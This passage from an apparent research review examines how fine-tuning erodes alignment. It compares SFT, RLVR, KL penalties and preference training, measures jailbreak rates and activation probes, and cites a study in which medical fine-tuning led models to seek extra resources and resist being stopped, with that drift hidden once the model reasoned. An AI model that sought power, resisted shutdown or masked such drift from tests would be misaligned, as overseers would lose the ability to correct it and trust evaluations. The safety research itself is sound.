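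For example, suppose a model's score falls from 60% to 58% on a benchmark with 5,000 questions. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a 90% confidence interval of about −3.6 to −0.4 points. This is within the 5-point margin, so the result counts as equivalent, even though a real decline is likely. With 500 questions, the interval would be about −7.1 to +3.1 points, and the same fall would be indeterminate.

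Four models and 15 metrics give 60 combinations. For each one, Elcock and colleagues averaged the changes from mathematics and code training.

| Method | Mean absolute change | Equivalent | Indeterminate | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.96 points | 32 | 10 | 18 |
| RLVR | 1.53 points | 47 | 10 | 3 |

Under SFT, 28 of the 60 values rose, 30 fell and two stayed the same. The changes ranged from −26.00 to +18.44 points, with the largest effects in controllability and safety. Harmful and beneficial changes were about equally common, so an average that kept the signs would have made the effect of SFT look small. Averaging over subtests also hid some change. Individual subtests moved by 8.76 points on average, and one fell by 67.6.

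All three shifts under RLVR occurred in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which refused more jailbreak prompts and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated considerably more often. RLVR therefore preserved most of what the benchmarks measured, including tendencies a developer might have wanted to change.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. SFT used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for mathematics and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for code, against $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for RLVR, took about twice as many steps, and had no KL penalty. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that such settings strongly affect how much of a model's earlier ability SFT destroys, so a gentler SFT run might have come closer to RLVR. Another likely reason for the difference is that RLVR trains on solutions the model wrote itself, which leaves less new style to learn. Each combination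 of model, method and dataset was run with only one seed.

The 5-point margin would be too wide for most measurements of preference drift. DPO raised ranking accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so a model could lose that entire gain and stay within the margin. A margin of a quarter or a third of the original gain would be more informative, though it would require many more held-out pairs.

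### When the changes appear

Elcock and colleagues also evaluated checkpoints saved during training. With SFT, the most affected metrics generally moved further from the baseline as training continued. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, mathematics training had lowered the instruction-following score by 7.39 points at the first evaluated checkpoint and by 11.83 at the last. Because more than 60% of the final loss had occurred by that first checkpoint, the researchers doubt that stopping early would prevent the damage. RLVR stayed near the baseline for most models and metrics.

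Some metrics worsened and then partly recovered under SFT, including sycophancy in one of the published examples. The model's internal representations kept moving further from the baseline, so a recovered score doesn't necessarily mean the model has returned to its earlier state. Elcock and colleagues suggest that early updates disturb many features at once and later ones mainly affect the task, but they did not test this.

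### A penalty for moving away

To test whether a constraint could reduce the changes, the researchers added an RLHF-style KL penalty to the SFT loss, with strength $\beta$ and the original instruction-tuned model as the reference. They tried three strengths on both tasks with the two 3-billion-parameter models. The table covers 112 subtest results.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Equivalent | Indeterminate | Shifted | Mean absolute change |
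|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 33 | 47 | 32 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 30 | 49 | 33 | 4.26 points |
| 0.10 | 35 | 50 | 27 | 3.80 points |
| 0.50 | 46 | 53 | 13 | 2.29 points |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, while the weakest had little effect. Nearly half of the results stayed indeterminate throughout, so the number of equivalent results probably understates how many metrics were stable. The penalty opposes all movement, good or bad, and it also reduced some of the improvements from plain SFT.

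Elcock and colleagues conclude that SFT with this penalty still preserves alignment less well than RLVR. That may be true, but 2.29 and 1.53 are not directly comparable, because 2.29 comes from subtests on two models and 1.53 from broader metrics on four. Subtests tend to show larger changes because they involve less averaging.

### Changes inside the model

The same study examined whether the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, changed along with its behaviour. For each of seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, the researchers gave the model contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. They averaged the activations for each group at one layer and measured the distance between the two averages. Dividing the distance after fine-tuning by the distance before gives a ratio, and a ratio below 1 means the fine-tuned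 model separates the two groups less clearly.

SFT lowered this ratio for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR mostly left it unchanged. A stronger KL penalty brought the ratio back toward 1. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.92 at higher values of $\beta$.

Across checkpoints, the change in separation correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven concepts. The correlations ranged in absolute value from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking, and all remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The correlations for power-seeking and sycophancy were negative. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the extracted direction may represent the absence of a behaviour, or that the metric runs the opposite way.

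These correlations support using internal measurements as a warning sign. However, the width of the confidence intervals implies only about 20 checkpoints per concept, and these are not fully independent because several came from related training runs. A longer or more aggressive run would change both the activations and the behaviour, which could produce a strong correlation even if neither change caused the other. The study also has no comparable measurement for preference pairs.

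### Six training objectives

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied how much the loss function matters when the task stays the same. They used LoRA to fine-tune models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, and compared six methods. The first four were SFT, DPO, SFT with a KL penalty, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. The fifth, inoculation prompting, adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model learns to associate such behaviour with the request. The sixth, conditional fine-tuning, marks the input with a control label such as "safe".

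With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, all six methods left the models about equally vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. With more data, successful attacks rose most steeply under SFT and DPO. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an attack success rate of 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompting.

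The pattern is less consistent when results are averaged over all amounts of data. On mathematics, ORPO had the lowest attack success rate at 6.8%, followed by SFT at 8.5%, while the KL penalty had the highest at 11.5%. On the other three datasets, every method fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with error margins of nearly 2 percentage points. The KL penalty in these experiments had a coefficient of 0.001, far below the values that had an effect in Elcock and colleagues' experiments.

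The data also differed slightly, because DPO and ORPO added unsafe responses as the rejected half of their pairs. This extra information could explain part of ORPO's advantage, but it can't explain all of it, since DPO had the same kind of pairs and did no better than SFT.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested whether the models endorsed statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Endorsement rose clearly under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. It did not change significantly with ORPO or the KL penalty at any dataset size. Inoculation prompting reduced jailbreaks but did not prevent the shift in expressed personality, so a model's good result on one safety test is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

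### Which examples cause the damage

Examples within a single harmless dataset can differ greatly in their effect. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with human-written responses. They measured the length of each example's loss gradient, which indicates how strongly the example would change the weights. They then trained on subsets of 3,000 examples, choosing the examples with the largest gradients, the examples with gradients closest to the median length, or a random selection.

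| Model | Training examples | Attack success rate | KL from pretrained model | KL from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 2.1% | – | – |
| | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | None | 3.2% | – | – |
| | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
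| | Median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Fine-tuning the Qwen model on the examples with the largest gradients raised the attack success rate by 16.3 points, compared with 3.7 points for examples near the median. Bach and colleagues report that capping the size of gradients during training was not enough, so the bigger steps these examples cause are not the only problem. Many of the examples were short-answer tasks, such as classification, for which an aligned model would normally write a longer reply. This fits the idea that a mismatch in style causes much of the harm.

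In a separate comparison on three models, training on examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better than training on those with median gradients, but performance on the new tasks was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower. Removing the most disruptive examples is therefore useful, but a stricter filter also removes some of what the model was supposed to learn.

Measured by KL divergence, the models that moved furthest from the aligned model also ended up closest to the pretrained one. This fits the theory of elasticity, in which something pulls models back toward their pretrained state. But people wrote the Dolly responses, in a plain style that may resemble pretraining text more than a chat model's output does. Imitating them would then bring the model closer to its pretrained version without any elastic force.

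Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients lined up with the difference between pretrained and aligned weights. Comparing all the weights gives cosines near zero, so they looked only at the weights that alignment had changed most. In one component of Qwen's final layer, the average cosine was 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for those near the median. In one component of Llama's final layer, the averages were 0.104 and 0.102. Middle layers showed no such difference. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, which seems right given how small the differences are.

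### When fine-tuning helps

Ordinary fine-tuning can also improve behaviour it does not target. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models in four settings and compared several ways of choosing the training data. Training on randomly chosen medical questions raised accuracy on a medical exam by 3.3 points but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by 6.9 points. Training on randomly chosen conversations about emotional support raised accuracy on school mathematics by 6.4 points and on general knowledge by 3.0 points, and every other selection method also improved both scores.

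They attribute the difference to how much the new task overlaps with the behaviour to be preserved. Before training, they calculated the share of candidate examples that would help the target task partly by moving the weights in directions that the preserved behaviour is sensitive to. The share was 77% in the medical setting and 8% in the emotional-support setting. Their selection method, which limits movement in those directions, reduced the TruthfulQA loss to 3.8 points but also reduced the gain on the medical exam to 1.5.

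The overlap score is better at predicting how hard the two effects are to separate than whether the side effect will be good or bad. A low score means the new task has little effect on the other behaviour, which would explain an absence of harm but not a 6-point gain in mathematics. Jung and colleagues suggest that emotional support and mathematics both draw on general knowledge and reasoning. A simpler explanation might be that the dialogues changed how the model presents its answers. Neither explanation has been established, and four settings are too few to rely on the score for predicting preference drift.

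### Domain training before preference training

Developers can also adapt a model to a domain first and train its preferences afterwards. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras trained models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with SFT and DPO on Reddit data beat the human-written reference summary in 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit and 58.1% on news. When the SFT stage used news articles instead, the model won 67.8% of comparisons on Reddit and 56.8% on news, so in this case adapting to the target domain first lowered the win rate on Reddit without raising it on news.

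The order of two SFT stages strongly affected the win rate on news, which was 56.4% after training on news and then Reddit but 35.2% after the reverse order. Karouzos and colleagues think that training on news last damaged the summarising skills the model had learned from Reddit. Their figures do not fit this explanation well, because the win rate on Reddit was 61.0% after the news stage, slightly above the 59.6% for SFT on Reddit alone. The reason for the effect is unclear, and a win rate in a new domain does not measure drift.

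### Whether small losses add up

A loss that seems unimportant after one round of fine-tuning could matter after many. Ten rounds that each lower preference accuracy by 1 point would lower it by 10 points in total. If each round were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy by 1 point, the typical net change would be about 3 points. In either case, each model would pass a 5-point equivalence test against the previous checkpoint, so researchers have to compare each model with the original baseline to detect accumulation.

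Few experiments on ordinary data show whether the damage grows steadily across tasks or comes mostly from one. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in sequence and reported a final attack success rate of 16.6% with ordinary training and 6.0% with median-gradient examples. The final rates alone cannot distinguish between the two patterns.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested accumulation more directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone they call "bliss", then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. Another language model rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

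With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each cycle started from the initial model, and the traits usually faded or stayed about the same. Amplification was rare and sensitive to small changes. In one case, a trait amplified with 24 initial examples but decayed with 26. In similar experiments with freely written documents instead of chat responses, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials.

With DPO, by contrast, traits grew stronger across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous checkpoint. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When Roe and colleagues restarted each cycle from the initial model, amplification almost disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

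The reference model helps to explain this. When the weights carry over, the reference changes with every cycle, as it did in Bhandari and colleagues' sequential training, so a model that stays fairly close to its reference each time can still drift far from the initial model. Restarting resets the reference to the initial model. A team that adapts a model repeatedly could likewise compute a KL penalty against the original aligned model.

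These experiments are not evidence that ordinary domain data cause the same build-up, because the DPO pairs favoured the model's own recent outputs over those of the initial model, which directly rewards moving away from the initial model. Legal documents or mathematics problems contain no such comparison. Carrying the weights over was not enough to cause the amplification, since a version of SFT that did so failed to reproduce it. Restarting would also require a developer to repeat any useful training from earlier rounds.

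### The missing before-and-after measurement

Nearly all of these studies measure behaviour rather than preference accuracy on held-out pairs. They count refusals, successful attacks, correct answers or wins according to a judge. Elcock and colleagues come closer with their log-probability tests. The controllability and sycophancy tests give the model a question with two possible answers, A and B, and the score depends on which answer the model assigns a higher probability. Another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities of two sentences that differ in how far they express a stereotype. None of these tests uses pairs of full responses like those in preference training, so their results can't be converted into a drift figure.

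A limited search found no study that reports preference accuracy on earlier pairs before and after SFT on ordinary domain data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a suitable score, ranking accuracy calculated from total log-probabilities, to compare SFT with DPO on 2,540 preference pairs. However, the test pairs come from the same benchmarks as the training pairs, so the score measures what the model learned from that data and can't show whether it lost earlier preferences.

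*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compares a model's preferences before and after fine-tuning, but it studies emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material causes bad behaviour elsewhere. After SFT on harmful medical data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model favoured the harmful response in 42% of legal pairs, up from 15%. This is a drift of 27 points in length-normalised accuracy, in a field absent from the training data. The result shows that SFT can change rankings far outside the subject of its training data, but it is weak evidence of how much harmless data would change them.

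The missing experiment would not be difficult. A team could train a model with DPO on a public preference dataset, score a few thousand held-out pairs, fine-tune the model on medical or legal data, and score the same pairs again. The pairs that the model ranked correctly before the domain fine-tuning but not after would also help identify the cause. If the chosen response was the longer one in most of these pairs, a change in style or length would be the likely reason. If most were pairs that the model had ranked incorrectly before DPO, that would be evidence of a return toward its pre-DPO state.

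## Training toward rejected responses, and how to tell it from domain adaptation

Training toward rejected responses is fine-tuning whose examples or labels favour the responses that raters turned down. It can be SFT with the rejected responses as targets, or preference training with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. Either can happen by accident, for instance when a program reads the chosen and rejected columns of a dataset in the wrong order. Researchers can also do either deliberately, as a control for their measurements.

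Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on legal documents and measures no drift. The preferences may have survived, or the metric may be unable to detect their loss, as with the Tülu 2 scores that DPO raised by only 0.2 points. The team can test the metric by returning to the same baseline checkpoint, training on reversed labels and scoring the same held-out pairs. A sharp fall in accuracy shows that the metric can detect drift, which makes the earlier result informative, but if accuracy hardly changes, that result means very little. The reversed preference can be a harmless one, such as plain paragraphs over bullet points, so the test doesn't require weakening a model's safety training.

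Reversing only some of the labels makes a poor control. For an ideally trained DPO model, reversing a random share $q$ of unanimous labels has the same effect as a split among raters. The formula that Chen and colleagues derived for such a model then implies that the log-probability gap between the two responses changes by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap widens by 11 if a quarter of the labels are reversed, stays the same if half are, and narrows by 11 if three quarters are. Training with a quarter of the labels reversed should therefore still strengthen the original preference. A team that expected the preference to weaken would wrongly conclude that its metric was insensitive.

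### A calculation with three responses

A very small model shows why the two kinds of training might look different. Suppose it can give only three responses to a prompt: the chosen one, the rejected one and an unrelated one that stands for the domain data. Each response has a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all three exponentials. The logits are 1 for the chosen response and 0 for each of the others, so the probabilities are 57.6%, 21.2% and 21.2%. The margin is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, which equals the difference between their logits, 1.

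One step of SFT toward a target response changes each logit $z_i$ by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i = \text{target}] - p_i\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the response's current probability and $\eta$ is the step size, here 0.5. The target's logit rises, and every other logit falls in proportion to its probability. In one step toward the unrelated response, the chosen logit falls by 0.29 and the rejected logit by 0.11. The margin shrinks to 0.82, because the more probable response had more to lose.

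| Training | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT toward the unrelated response | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| SFT toward the rejected response | 1.00 | 0.32 | −0.24 |
| DPO with reversed labels, $\beta = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

DPO with reversed labels turns the margin negative at the third step, where it reaches −0.17. It raises the rejected logit and lowers the chosen one by equal amounts, and leaves the unrelated logit unchanged. Its updates shrink as the margin falls, so it takes more steps here than SFT toward the rejected response.

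With very small steps, the margin $m$ changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dm}{d\tau} = -(p_c - p_r) \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{dm}{d\tau} = -(1 + p_c - p_r)$$

for SFT toward the unrelated and the rejected response respectively. Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\tau$ is the number of steps times the step size. When the margin reaches zero, $p_c$ equals $p_r$ and the rate for the unrelated response is also zero. Training toward the unrelated response can therefore shrink the margin but never reverse it. By the time the unrelated response has a probability of 99%, the margin is about 0.15 and still positive. Training toward the rejected response has no such stopping point and carries the margin through zero.

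The result also holds for finite steps. When the margin is positive, $p_c - p_r$ is less than half of it, so a step of size up to 2 toward the unrelated response cannot reverse the ranking.

### What the calculation leaves out

Each response in the calculation has its own logit, but in a real model all responses depend on the same weights, so raising the probability of one response can raise the probability of another. *ORPO* (2024) reports that when a 350-million-parameter model was fine-tuned only on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together. This is unsurprising, since both are fluent English answers to the same question and often share many words.

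The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) also describes chosen and rejected responses both becoming less probable during DPO training of Nvidia's model, while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen responses were of high quality.

Shared weights can be added to the calculation by assuming that a fraction $\rho$ of every push on one logit also reaches the other, which multiplies every change in the margin by $1-\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the first step toward the rejected response lowers the margin from 1 to only 0.93, compared with 0.32 when nothing is shared. The same factor weakens training toward the chosen response, which may help explain why SFT on chosen responses barely raised ranking accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiments. By symmetry, SFT on rejected responses may barely lower it.

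That inference is uncertain because Chen and colleagues' SFT runs started from pretrained models, whereas a test of drift starts from a model whose preference training may have made the rejected responses very improbable. SFT updates are strongest for improbable targets, so SFT could undo much of that suppression. One limited search found no direct test of SFT on rejected responses, so the size of its effect on preference accuracy is an open question here.

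It is also unclear how much worse such a model would write, since a rejected response may itself be good. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* criticises DPO for "unlearning" high-quality rejected responses, which happens because its loss ignores the size of the quality gap between the two responses. SFT on such responses could reverse many rankings and still produce a competent assistant.

Because responses share weights, training on a pair can also raise the probability of a response outside it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives examples of unsafe prompts for which a model initially generated two refusals. After DPO on training sets that included these prompts, the model complied with them. In terms of the three-response calculation, both responses in the pair were harmless, but training raised the probability of a harmful third. Checking the labels for errors would not have found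 this problem, because it can occur even when every label is correct.

### What reversed labels do to a trained model

Im and Li (2024) ran the most direct test in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*. They used DPO to train Llama 2 7B to answer "Yes" to statements that fit a persona, such as agreeableness, and "No" to statements that don't. Each persona had 500 statements of each kind. They then reversed the labels and trained again, starting from either the base model or the DPO-trained model. The loss on the reversed labels fell significantly faster in the model that had already learned the original preference.

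Im and Li attribute this to what they call distinguishability, the distance between the model's average internal representation of the preferred statements and that of the others. In their experiments, models trained with DPO learned faster when this distance was larger, and the training also increased the distance. A model that has learned to separate the two kinds of statement can then use the same separation to learn the opposite preference. Im and Li also prove that, all else equal, the upper limit on the change in the last layer's weights grows with this distance. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger change, so the main evidence for faster learning comes from the experiments. The results for personas also held for Mistral 7B.

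Im and Li repeated the comparison on HH-RLHF. The gap in log-probability between preferred and non-preferred responses returned nearly to its base-model level within the first 100 steps of training on reversed labels. They conclude that further training can mostly undo preference training at an early stage. They report the loss and this gap but not accuracy on held-out pairs, so the result cannot be converted into a drift figure.

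*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers another explanation for the speed, the theory of elasticity. It reports that more deeply aligned models return faster to their pretrained distribution when further training works against the alignment. On this view, the reversed labels mostly trigger that return.

An elastic return and reversed labels could both bring the gap back to the base model's level, but only reversed labels would be expected to keep pushing it well below that. A second run from the same checkpoint on ordinary data would also help tell them apart. If the gap moved back toward the base level in that run too, reversed labels could not be the only cause.

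Ranking accuracy could miss much of this change. DPO with reversed labels has to close the whole gap on a correctly ranked pair before the ranking flips, just as DPO with correct labels does on a wrongly ranked pair. Chen and colleagues found that DPO with correct labels fixed under 10% of wrongly ranked pairs. If the same rate applied in reverse to a model that ranks 620 of 1,000 pairs correctly, accuracy would fall by at most about 6 points, so a small fall in ranking accuracy is weak evidence against reversed labels.

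Chen and colleagues also sorted the pairs by whether the model ranked them correctly before and after training. Even with correct labels, the model went from ranking some pairs correctly to ranking them incorrectly, and loss generally fell except on those pairs. Some of these flips should therefore be expected in any preference training.

### Swapped labels and the stances a model takes

The bullet-point control would test a preference about style. *Value Drifts* (October 2025) examines whether preference training can change a model's positions on contested topics, and one of its experiments labels the same pairs both ways. The evaluation uses 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. The model writes five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic.

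The study measures drift magnitude and drift time. Magnitude is the average probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its average at the start. Time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value. If the average probability of support rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and first comes close to its peak after 300 of 1,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.30 and the drift time is 0.3.

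SFT on ordinary instruction data changed stances quickly. On immigration, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became more neutral by 0.38 after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with a drift time of 0.09. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers, instead raised the model's support by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a position on immigration, but the shifts matched the datasets' leanings. Of the relevant WildChat examples, 72.3% were neutral, and 62% of a sample of the neutral ones resembled refusals. Of the relevant Alpaca examples, 67% were supportive.

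Preference training on standard data changed stances less. On UltraFeedback, most changes were 0.20 or smaller, although SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27. The study attributes the generally small changes to the fact that the two responses in most standard pairs differ little in stance. Reversing the labels on such pairs would mostly change the model's style rather than its positions.

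To widen the gap, the researchers had a larger model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one set of models with the supportive response as chosen and another set with the labels swapped. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had first gone through SFT on WildChat. The averages over all 11 topics are calculated from the study's per-topic results.

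| Method | Rise in support when support is chosen | Rise in opposition when opposition is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| DPO, average of 11 topics | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SimPO, immigration | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| SimPO, average of 11 topics | 0.17 | 0.01 |

DPO shifted the model toward whichever stance the labels preferred, support or opposition. The study concludes that DPO amplifies stances the model already favours and shifts it only partway toward the others. The averages do not show such a clear contrast, because opposition rose more than support. Support was often higher to begin with, so it may have had less room to rise.

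SimPO training on the same pairs hardly moved the model toward opposition. The third method, RLHF with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, changed this model little in either direction. A team that tried reversed labels with only one of these methods could therefore conclude that its metric was faulty when in fact the training had not changed the model.

The algorithms themselves may not explain the differences, because the DPO runs used a learning rate 20 times that of the SimPO and PPO runs. The results for models that started from Alpaca are also hard to use, because the study reports identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model, and at least one set is probably a copying error. In those figures, PPO shifted the model substantially toward opposition, contrary to the study's general conclusion that PPO preserves earlier stances.

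These runs show how far preference training can move a model when the responses differ clearly in stance. They don't show how easily an earlier preference can be undone, because none of them trained a model first on one set of labels and then on the reversed labels.

### Harmful data in known proportions

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) varied the share of harmful answers in the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. This design separates the effect of the data's content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The data came from 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. The experiment used SFT on Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase.

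This resembles SFT on rejected responses, because each harmful answer is paired with a better answer to the same question. But the models had not first gone through preference training on these pairs, and Kaplan scored newly written answers instead of ranking fixed ones.

The tests covered subjects other than medicine. Thirty questions, which Kaplan calls the self-interest battery, tested whether the model would decline resources or powers beyond what its task needed. Another thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions had six wordings. The tests also included 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classified the answers.

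Kaplan measured drift as the difference between each model's share of acceptable answers and that of the 0% model, which was fine-tuned only on correct advice. Changes caused by medical fine-tuning in general affect both models, so they cancel out. The table shows the fall in acceptable answers on the self-interest questions, in percentage points.

| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
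|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

Qwen's drift grew steadily with the share of harmful answers when reasoning was off, but the same weights showed no detectable drift at shares up to 75% when reasoning was on. In a separate run of the 75% model, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the fall from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler of the same length may also have hidden some of it, but that result was less certain.

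The model's reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers, so it was not reasoning toward bad answers and then writing good ones. Kaplan suggests that fine-tuning on examples without reasoning mainly changed the model's direct answers, or that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training. A ceiling effect could also explain part of the difference, because reasoning brings all the models close to a perfect score, but it is too small to explain a gap of about 30 points.

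Preference accuracy is normally measured on a fixed response placed directly after the prompt. For a reasoning model, this is closer to Kaplan's test with reasoning off, so it might detect drift that doesn't appear in the model's usual answers.

The comparison with the 0% model mattered because correct medical advice also had side effects. After fine-tuning on correct advice, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan labels these observations exploratory. For Qwen with reasoning on, the refusal rate was 87.1% before fine-tuning, 78.6% after correct advice and 62.3% after harmful advice. Comparing only the rates before and after harmful advice would show a fall of 24.8 points, but 8.5 of those points also occurred with correct advice. The test had only 35 requests, so the 8.5 points could be noise.

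The same subtraction works for preference accuracy. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of the baseline checkpoint, $A_{\text{clean}}$ the accuracy after fine-tuning on clean data and $A_{\text{mixed}}$ the accuracy after the same fine-tuning with suspect examples substituted, then

$$A_0 - A_{\text{mixed}} = (A_0 - A_{\text{clean}}) + (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{mixed}})$$

The first bracket is the drift from ordinary fine-tuning, and the second is the additional drift from the suspect examples. The method requires a clean version of the dataset that matches the original in size, subject and style. Otherwise the second bracket also includes drift caused by any mismatch.

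Kaplan also had each model answer every question twice to see how much the results varied when nothing had changed. The difference on the self-interest questions was statistically significant in only 2 of 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. The test could reliably detect a fall of about 3 points on these questions with reasoning on, but the fall had to be at least about 6.5 to 11 points with reasoning off and for Llama. The 4.7-point fall at a 25% share is therefore too small to count as established.

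### Expected signs of each cause

The experiments and the three-response calculation suggest that the two kinds of training should usually produce different patterns on held-out pairs. The table lists expected patterns, not results from a direct comparison.

| Sign | Ordinary domain data | Training toward rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Accuracy can fall, rise or stay the same | Accuracy falls on pairs like those in training |
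| Dose response | Change may grow with the amount of training | Fall grows with the share of rejected targets or reversed labels, sometimes only past a threshold |
| Accuracy below 50% | Unlikely unless the domain favours features of the rejected responses | Possible with enough training |
| Flips | Many in both directions | Mostly from right to wrong |
| Spread to other domains | Follows shared features such as length or format | Strongest on similar pairs, but can reach other subjects |

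Whether a score rises or falls is the weakest sign of training toward rejected responses. In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, ordinary SFT lowered about as many scores as it raised, so a fall is common even when the data contains no rejected responses. A rise is more informative, since training on reversed labels should not improve accuracy on similar pairs unless only a minority of the labels are reversed.

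A dose response is more useful if the total amount of data stays fixed, because adding reversed pairs also adds training steps, which alone can increase drift. Kaplan kept the total fixed by replacing correct answers with harmful ones. The response may not be gradual, though. Qwen with reasoning on showed a threshold, and ideal DPO training changes direction only when half the labels are reversed.

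The meaning of an accuracy below 50% depends on the scoring rule. Under ranking accuracy, it means little on HH-RLHF, where many models already score about 46%. Under reference-relative accuracy, with the original model as the reference, it means that the gap is narrower than it was before preference training on more than half of the pairs. Under the other rules, researchers can use the accuracy measured before preference training as the threshold instead of 50%.

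One-sided flips are harder to produce by chance. If 40 of 1,000 pairs change and 38 go from right to wrong, the change has a systematic cause. That cause could still be length or style, so the flipped pairs should be checked for both. If the shift disappears when the two responses have equal length, it is probably not a reversal of the underlying judgement.

Changes that spread beyond the training topic are also ambiguous evidence. Kaplan's medical data changed answers about the model's own resources, a subject the training examples did not cover. An average score can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. In his preliminary test of seven kinds, training on fully harmful advice lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, within the noise, but acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points.

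### Why one accuracy figure cannot identify the cause

Accuracy can fall from 62% to 59% through many flips in both directions or through a few that nearly all go one way. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show which happened, though this is one of the more useful signs in the table.

The argument also depends on both kinds of training being able to produce the same fall in accuracy, which is easy to accept for moderate falls. A run on reversed labels that lowers accuracy from 62% to 30% will normally pass through values near 59% on the way. Training on domain data could also lower accuracy by a few points, because a small change in response length could be enough. No experiment described here has measured both causes on the same pairs, so this premise rests on reasoning about mechanisms.

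A 3-point fall in accuracy can be evidence of reversed labels and still leave them an unlikely explanation. If such a fall is twice as likely after training on reversed labels as after ordinary domain training, and 1 in 50 datasets has reversed labels, the fall raises the probability of reversed labels from 2% to about 4%. A fall to 5% accuracy would be much stronger evidence, because ordinary domain training would rarely reverse nearly every ranking. Even then, a length bias could be responsible if the chosen response is longer in almost every pair.

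A developer who has the training data should inspect them. Reading a sample of pairs would quickly show whether the labels are all reversed, and a search could find targets copied from the rejected responses. Inferring the cause from accuracy is mainly useful when the data are unavailable, as with a model fine-tuned by another company, or when the examples are too varied to judge their effect by reading them.

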